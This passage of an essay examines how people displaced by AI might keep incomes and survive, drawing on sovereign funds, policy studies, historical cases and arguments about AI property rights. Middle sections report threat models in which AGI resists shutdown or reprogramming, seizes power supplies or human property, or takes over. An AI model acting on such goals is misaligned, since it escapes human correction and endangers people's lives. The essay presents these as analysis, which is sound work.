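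Alaska's constitution protected the fund's principal from politicians, but the dividend was safe only as long as they feared voters. That was enough until the state ran short of money. Legislators then chose to cut the dividend, though not end it, rather than introduce a state income tax. A $1,000 cut takes as much from a poor child as from an oil executive. Alaskans could not prevent this even though they had votes and jobs and were used to receiving the money.

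Norway pays no such dividend. By law, the state's net oil income goes into its fund, and money can leave only when parliament votes to use it in the national budget. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits average spending to the fund's expected real return, which they first estimated at 4 per cent a year and now estimate at 3. Three per cent of the fund's $2.2 trillion is about $11,800 per resident, close to the $12,000 payment considered earlier. Norwegians receive this money as public services, pensions and lower taxes, so Trammell and Ho consider the arrangement closer to free services than to a dividend.

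Norway's rules mainly protect the money from new governments that want to spend it too soon. The central bank manages the fund and invests it only abroad, so ministers can't use it to rescue a local factory and win votes. But no Norwegian owns a share of the fund, and an ordinary majority in parliament could drop the 3 per cent guideline. The parties have kept it for a quarter of a century, perhaps because each expects to govern again and wants the money to be there. Norway has also been much richer than Alaska, so its politicians haven't had to choose between keeping the guideline and paying for schools.

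### Two evaluations from Google DeepMind

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for coping with the disruption AI may cause. It considers each policy's feasibility, its effect on people's agency and democratic power, how well it would protect their welfare, and how it would hold up in different economic scenarios. The DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, published the essay and says its essays are not Google's official view.

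A policy that works in every economic scenario might still be easy to repeal. Being quick to introduce can even make a cash payment less secure, because the next parliament can abolish it just as quickly.

Google DeepMind has also published a technical paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, which covers 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. Several automated agents assessed them in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer uses human labour. The paper recommends phasing in a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

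A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. For example, it might guarantee $12,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 would receive $7,000, and someone earning $24,000 would receive nothing. If wages disappeared, people with no other income would automatically get the full $12,000, which is partly why the policy suits such different scenarios.

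The paper calls its strategy "least regret", which usually means choosing the policy that never falls far short of the best one. Suppose retraining scores 9 if disruption is mild and 2 if all jobs disappear, while a basic income scores 3 and 8. A negative income tax that scored 6 and 7 would not be the best policy in either case, but it would fall short by at most 3 points, while each of the others could fall short by 6.

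Automated agents can apply the same criteria to hundreds of combinations of policy and scenario, and researchers can rerun them with different assumptions. But agents built on similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Nobody can check their scores for an economy without labour against real data. Researchers could instead test whether such a system would have predicted that Alaska's dividend would last for decades and that America's 2021 child payments would lapse within months. Until a system passes tests like that, its rankings are useful mainly for finding policies that deserve closer study. A negative income tax is an ordinary tax law that a majority can repeal, so the case for it is stronger during the transition than after people have lost their leverage.

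### Who writes the settlement, and when

AI companies have begun to propose settlements. Besides its public fund, OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and Anthropic has raised the idea of taxing computing power. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks such plans will fail. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), he argues that major American social contracts have come out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers, the populist Huey Long and a mass movement for old-age pensions. Hall compares the companies' plans to a settlement offer made before negotiations have started. He expects voters who lose their jobs during a boom to demand far more, such as bans on AI in some industries.

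Hall predicts that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He calls the number arbitrary but supports it with recent estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about a point. A rise of 2 points could therefore have changed the result in 2024. Those estimates come from ordinary downturns, in which output usually falls along with employment, so they may be a poor guide to a boom without jobs. But people also vote on what happens to neighbours and others like them, so the backlash could spread well beyond the unemployed. The backlash had hardly begun in the spring of 2026, when no more than 1 per cent of Americans in a Fox News poll named AI as the most important issue.

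Hall's view of history fits the evidence from Oman, where a rebellion brought schools and clinics. It also implies that if people organise only after the layoffs begin, they will start to bargain just as they are losing their power in the workplace, and will have to rely mostly on their votes. But countries can sometimes act early. Norway's parliament passed the law creating the country's fund in 1990, six years before the government had any money to put in. Since an elected parliament did this, not the oil industry, the example gives the AI companies little support.

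Hall would rather the companies provided data on how AI is affecting jobs and helped design measures that start automatically. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic promises $200 million for large trials and evaluations of public policies. In the accompanying framework, it says that if jobs disappeared faster than the economy could adapt, it would support government rules to slow the losses, provided they applied to every company. Slower job losses would give people more time to bargain while employers still needed them.

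RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports on 26 tabletop games that the American research organisation ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In a typical game, ten to sixteen people had two hours to respond to an AI crisis. The players included former government officials, business and civil-society leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, they warned that AI could displace workers faster than unemployment insurance or retraining could respond. They also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and gain control of the political process.

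The games are better at exposing gaps in a government's plans than at forecasting. The organisers supplied the crisis, so the players' alarm is not evidence that one is coming. Most players were professionals who were used to being consulted, and they may not have reacted as unemployed people would. Players could decide on an emergency payment in two hours, but they could not find out whether it would survive the next five elections. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the results, so the themes may partly reflect how the tool sorted the notes.

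Like Hall, RAND wants measures that start automatically. It proposes emergency payments that a government authorises in advance and that begin when job losses pass a threshold. This would help with the commitment problem, because politicians would have to act to stop the payments, and in a divided legislature doing nothing is usually easier. The United States has extended unemployment benefits in this way since 1970. However, the threshold would need to be chosen carefully, because official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it, so the unemployment rate in a post-work society could be close to zero.

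### What happened to groups that lost their power

Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect support to end when people stop being useful, given how many pensioners and disabled people rich countries already support. They explain this support partly by how taxes are enforced. Rich people's taxes fund the courts that would punish any one of them for cheating, so each keeps paying. This arrangement doesn't require the recipients to work, and it could last indefinitely. But the taxpayers could also agree to end it, and ten thousand families could do that more easily than a hundred million households.

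Voters have successfully defended benefits in the past. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson found that Thatcher and Ronald Reagan cut much less than they had hoped, because millions of people depended on the programmes and opposed the cuts. Britain later restored the link between pensions and earnings. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that people who now oppose wealth taxes may change their minds when they no longer need the rich to make the economy grow. It also proposes that governments ask AI companies now to make their systems obey the government if it conflicts with the company. That would protect voters from the companies, but not from a government that stopped holding elections.

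Japan's samurai are a closer parallel to people who have become redundant, because they lost their military role within a few years. This hereditary warrior class and their families made up about one in twenty Japanese. They lived on stipends that took roughly a third of the new national government's budget. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which gave it an army of commoners. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds, and inflation soon reduced what the interest would buy. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, the new army defeated them. The ministers who ended the stipends were mostly samurai themselves. Sympathy for their own class did not stop them from ending the payments, though it may help explain why they gave any compensation.

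Black Americans in the South lost the right to vote even though the Fifteenth Amendment, which in 1870 prohibited states from denying the vote on grounds of race, was never repealed. Once the federal government stopped enforcing it, southern states excluded Black voters through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. The state's plantations still depended on Black workers as much as before, so their economic usefulness did not protect their votes either. Congress relied on the amendment to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965, after most of the people who had lost the vote had died.

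Britain's landed aristocracy fared much better than the samurai. The House of Lords lost its power to block laws permanently in 1911, and heavy inheritance taxes later forced many families to sell land. Yet by one recent estimate the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 per cent of England. They kept so much partly because millions of homeowners and businesses relied on the same property laws, so a government could not easily have abolished them for aristocrats alone. The samurai lacked this protection because nobody else lived on a stipend.

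## Whether a balance of power would protect human survival

British aristocrats kept much of their land partly because millions of other owners relied on the same laws. Rival states, companies or AI systems might protect redundant people in a similar way if each needed rules that the others would respect. According to the fifth premise, the will to support such people is unreliable over long periods or under competition. A balance of power, in which several actors are strong enough that none can control all the others, could make that will more reliable if rivals stopped one another from abusing people, or less reliable if looking after people made an actor fall behind.

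### Who might hold the power

After full automation, power could rest with one dominant human group, with several powers under human control, or with AI systems themselves.

| Who holds power | What could protect people who are not needed | What could threaten them |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant human group | It has no rival to keep up with, so it can easily afford to be kind | Nobody can make it pay or escape it |
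| Several powers under human control | Rivals restrain one another, and people may find refuge or allies abroad | Each power gains by spending less on people, and a war could kill them |
| AI systems | They may want secure property and stable laws for their own sake | They may want the land and energy that people live on, and may not care about people at all |

In the hypothetical country, supporting the whole population takes less than 4 per cent of output, and a group with no rivals could pay that indefinitely. But everyone's income would depend on the same few people and their heirs.

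Having several powers would spread the risk. Suppose again that support has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending for good, which gives it about a 50 per cent chance of ending within seventy years. If five powers each ran that risk independently, the chance of support ending in all five within seventy years would be only about 3 per cent, but the chance of it ending in at least one would be 97 per cent. However, rivals watch and copy one another, so their decisions would not be independent.

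AI systems could gain power without a revolt if competition pushed companies to let them make more of their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may in effect own themselves. A government whose ministers approved everything their AI advisers proposed would still appear to be run by people.

### When rivals protect the weak

Rivalry can give a government a reason to treat people better. In December 1952, the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was supplying material for communist propaganda, and urged it to rule against segregated schools. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the goodwill of newly independent countries. After full automation, a government would have less reason to seek the goodwill of foreigners, unless they still had something it wanted.

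People can also leave. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall, largely because it was losing its workers. A state with no use for its people might be glad to see them go. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people sail to Florida from the port of Mariel, and sent some prisoners and psychiatric patients with them.

Emigrants also need a country that will take them. At the Évian Conference in July 1938, delegates from 32 countries discussed Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, but almost every country declined to admit many more. If every power regarded newcomers as a cost, the right to leave would give people little protection.

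A balance of power may not protect those who are too weak to be part of it. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages, partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much on the others. They preserved the balance, but Poland ceased to exist as a state for more than a century.

### Living on property among machines

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law to protect humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says people should choose future robots the way they would choose a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices, people they like and protection from theft and violence. They don't much care how the locals answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks that if vastly more capable robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, even a modest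 retirement income would buy a comfortable place in their rich world.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thinks that having each generation pay the next, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties would be easier and safer than proving that AI systems, and all the systems they go on to build, will have benign values.

Retirees usually have savings, which the law protects. People with no property would gain little from Hanson's arrangement beyond physical safety, unless someone gave them capital before they lost their wages.

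Even owners need AI systems to accept the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain why systems with goals of their own might refuse. Under current law, an AGI belongs to the company that built it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it, so the AGI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this conflict as a game. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 points each instead of 3,000.

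A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the loser would have no court left in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make ordinary contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than it could have won by attacking.

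Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each side values every trade 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 points, less than attacking. The argument works only if the players are very patient or trade extremely often. It also depends on trust, since attacking is still the best move for anyone who expects an attack, as they acknowledge.

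They also acknowledge that the peace would fail once humans had nothing to offer. Humans could sell their land and other resources, but only once. After that, they would depend on comparative advantage to keep their work worth buying, as in Smith's argument, and it would no longer do so if AI systems were short of energy. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Their proposal could therefore protect people during the transition, but not once they were fully redundant.

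In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on human work. He asks why the other 49 American states don't confiscate Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody else would feel their property was safe afterwards, and he cites the Russian economy's collapse after the Bolsheviks abolished private trade in 1918. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans did nothing but collect dividends.

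Confiscating everything in Alaska would also bring other Americans only a small, one-time gain of about $3,000 each. And governments have often robbed one group without alarming the rest. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokee from their land. Assadi points out that this made other Native American nations less willing to trust US offers. But settlers' titles stayed secure, and the American economy kept growing. Argentina likewise took workers' pension accounts without seizing other investors' shares in the same companies.

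Assadi admits that his argument would fail if one AI became far stronger than everyone else, if AI systems were so good at acting together that they didn't need property rights, or if they agreed to respect only one another's property. He thinks these outcomes are more likely if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly, which he compares to the British arrival in Tasmania, where colonists killed most of the native people and deported the rest. If AI systems spread gradually through organisations that also include humans, he expects the two to coexist more like Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach.

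Several critics consider even this too hopeful. Mowshowitz collected some of their replies to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares asserting a legal claim on a superintelligence to waving a crayon-written card at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says property has not survived past changes of this size. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might jointly take human property while respecting their own, as powerful groups have often done to weak but wealthy ones. He adds that if AI systems can own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it, even without taking anything from humans.

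Together, his two points suggest that people might be safest when they owned too little to be worth taking. If humans held a thousandth of all wealth, AI systems would gain only 0.1 per cent by seizing it, and might well prefer not to disrupt their own laws. However, that thousandth might include most of the Earth's surface, which AI systems would have much more reason to seize.

### What generosity costs in a race

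Powers that leave people's property alone could still refuse to support people who have none, because a ruthless rival could invest the money instead. Suppose two equal blocs each earn 30 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything and grows at 30 per cent, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on people each year and grows at 27 per cent. After 50 years the generous bloc holds only about 24 per cent of their combined wealth, and its share continues to fall. If it spent 1 per cent of its earnings instead, it would hold about 47 per cent after 50 years.

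A fixed cost per person works differently, because it takes a shrinking share of a growing surplus. Let each bloc start with capital of 100, so that its first year's surplus is 30. The generous bloc spends 3 on its people in the first year and the same amount every year afterwards. Its capital after *t* years is

*K* = 90 × 1.3^*t* + 10

while its rival has 100 × 1.3^*t*. The generous bloc soon has about 90 per cent as much capital as its rival, and the gap stops widening. After ten years, upkeep takes less than 1 per cent of its surplus.

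| The generous bloc's spending on people | Share of combined wealth after 50 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent of surplus | 24 per cent | Falls towards zero |
| Always 1 per cent of surplus | 47 per cent | Takes about 500 years from the start to fall to 24 per cent |
| 3 every year | 47 per cent | Stays there |
| 3 in the first year, rising by 20 per cent a year | 41 per cent | Stays there |

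In the last row, the cost of upkeep rises, either because land and energy become more expensive or because people expect a better life as the economy grows. The handicap levels off as long as this cost rises more slowly than the bloc's wealth, but if people insist on a constant share of output, the bloc keeps falling further behind.

At a growth rate of 30 per cent, a power with 90 per cent of its rival's capital is about five months behind. That gap would hardly matter if both powers could survive an attack and strike back, as nuclear powers can today, but it might be fatal if a weapon developed five months earlier could disarm the other side. A bloc with many people and little capital would be in more danger. If supporting its people took half its surplus in the first year, it would end up more than two and a half years behind an equally rich rival that spent nothing on this. Most of the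 handicap would also arise in the early years, when a government would be under the most pressure to cut spending.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of such a race in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Beings that spend resources on art, conversation or play might lose out to beings that spend everything on growth and reproduction. He thought only a "singleton", his term for a single authority at the highest level of decision-making, could reliably prevent this. But if a small group controlled the singleton, everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill.

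In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also thought that in a multipolar outcome, where several powers remain, humans' total income could grow enormously if they kept their capital, even though nobody needed their labour. But he thought employers could copy digital workers until wages fell to the cost of running them. He also thought the outcome might not stay multipolar, because one power could later pull far ahead or the powers could merge by treaty.

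### Harm that nobody intends

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, describes how competition could kill people without any power wanting them dead. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies handing their management over to AI systems, one by one. The automated companies work faster, so they trade more and more with one another. One makes steel, another makes machines from it, and a third uses the machines to mine more ore. Governments can't keep up with the companies and find them too useful to stop. By the time people understand that this network doesn't serve them, they depend on it for basic needs. It gradually uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. One company holding back wouldn't prevent this, because another would take its place.

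Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubted that competition alone would do this. If people had AI systems that faithfully served them, those systems could invest on their behalf and warn them of danger. He also thought that people who spent a little on themselves would lose their share of wealth very slowly. If everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and one person saves 95 per cent, that person still has about 70 per cent of their original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. This is a good answer for people who own capital, but not for people who have nothing to invest. An AI that warned someone about polluted water also could not by itself stop a foreign factory from polluting it.

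Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for a situation in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. This could start with competition for land. American farmers paid an average rent of about $160 an acre for cropland in 2024, and solar developers commonly offer several times as much. Solar farms still cover only a tiny part of the country's farmland because demand for electricity is limited. That limit would disappear if AI systems could put any amount of power to valuable use. Feeding one person takes roughly half an acre of cropland, which costs about $80 a year at the 2024 rent. If competition for solar sites raised the rent a hundredfold, the land alone would cost $8,000 a year, more than the $6,000 that the whole of subsistence costs in the invented country.

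Even if nobody stole anything, farmers would rent their fields to the highest bidder and become rich, while people on a fixed payment could no longer afford bread. Better farming could reduce the harm by growing the same food on less land. A government could also reserve farmland for food, though it would then have less energy than a rival that didn't.

People might also lose access to goods they could in principle still pay for. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the supply chains that humans rely on. A factory that makes spare parts for water pumps, for example, needs enough customers to stay open. If most of them disappeared, the rest might be unable to find parts at any price they could afford. Anything that took only computing power could still be abundant, so a person might have endless entertainment but no reliable heating.

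### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano has argued that people could survive even if those in power cared about them very little. If the invented country's economy kept growing by 30 per cent a year and upkeep cost no more than before, upkeep would fall from 3.75 per cent of output to less than a thousandth of 1 per cent within about 32 years. In exchanges in 2023 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Christiano applied this reasoning to AI systems that had taken over the world. He argued that an AI with access to the resources of space would give up only a tiny fraction of them by sparing humanity. But he did not regard survival as assured, and in a post that April he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent.

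Soares replied that a mind need not have even a trace of kindness. Humans acquired it through a particular evolutionary history that AI systems don't share. An AI might also care slightly about something related to people without wanting them to live as they choose. It might be satisfied with recordings of them, or with altered humans who were easier to keep.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky considered what a superintelligence would give up by leaving the Earth a little sunlight. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, but Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI maximizing its energy supply would take the Earth's share too.

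The analogy shows that being able to afford something doesn't create a wish to pay for it, but not that the wish is rare among humans. Rich people give large sums to strangers, though usually not to any stranger who asks, and governments have protected about a sixth of the world's land for nature. These examples support Christiano if humans stay in control, but they also show the limits of slight concern. Most people would have liked passenger pigeons to survive, yet American hunters wiped them out because few people cared enough to stop the trade.

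Keeping humans alive also requires a habitable planet, which rapid growth could threaten long before space offered an alternative. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If this grew by 30 per cent a year, in about 35 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Well before then, the industry involved could make the planet too hot to live on. To keep people alive, the powers might have to restrict their growth on Earth, a far greater sacrifice than providing food and shelter. That sacrifice might become trivial only after most industry had moved into space.

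If there were several powers, it would be more likely that at least one cared about human survival. If one of five powers wanted to shelter people, and the others left it alone, some humans would survive. But a single power could ruin the air or the climate for everyone, and the balance that stops rivals from attacking one another might also stop them from forcing that power to stop.

### What powers could promise one another

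If every power paid for its people's upkeep, none would fall behind by doing so. A treaty could require this. Unlike most human rights treaties, it would give the parties a selfish reason to enforce it, because a bloc paying for its own people would want to be sure that its rival was paying too.

They would need to check more than a budget.

| Promise | What inspectors could check | How a power could cheat |
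|---|---|---|
| An adequate income for everyone | Payments and the local prices of food, housing and energy | Strip people of citizenship or residence so that they no longer count |
| Food and medical care | Death rates, children's growth and private interviews | Falsify records or show inspectors a few well-kept towns |
| Land and water reserved for people | Satellite images and water samples | Reserve poor land and use the good land for industry |
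| Limits on heat and pollution | Temperatures, emissions and energy use | Hide the source or blame a rival |

Inspectors can fail badly at this. In June 1944 the Nazis cleaned and decorated the Theresienstadt ghetto for a visit by the International Red Cross, after deporting thousands of prisoners to make it look less crowded. The Red Cross delegate wrote a favourable report. Counting missiles is easier, but arms inspectors still need the consent of the country they inspect. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

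The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty adopted in 1966, already commits more than 170 countries to recognise everyone's right to adequate food, clothing and housing. China ratified it in 2001, while the United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. North Korea joined in 1981 and was still a party when famine struck in the 1990s. A committee reviews each country's reports but cannot punish violations.

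Even with stronger enforcement, the powers could agree to cancel the payments together, and none would fall behind the others. Like Poland in the eighteenth century, the people receiving the payments would have no part in the agreement. They would be safer if they also held something the powers could not cancel by agreement, such as land, capital, or a veto over changes to the treaty.

The United States and China took a much smaller step in September 2026, when President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for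 global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. In November, Bessent said the two countries expected to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Even setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents will take work. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American broadcaster VOA, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Experts who spoke to VOA didn't expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules for AI.

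After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a further agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This could reduce the risk of an accidental war, which would threaten everyone's survival. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, in a separate meeting the same day, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But a single loyal officer could satisfy the rule about human involvement, so it would not preserve the leverage people have when an army needs hundreds of thousands of them. As Bessent described it, the rule also covers only military operations, not robot police.

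None of the published terms mention incomes, food or land for people who lose their jobs to AI. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, came closest to the subject in May, when he suggested that the two governments could exchange experience in managing AI's effects on society, including on youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A binding guarantee seems unlikely any time soon. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and that same week his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.
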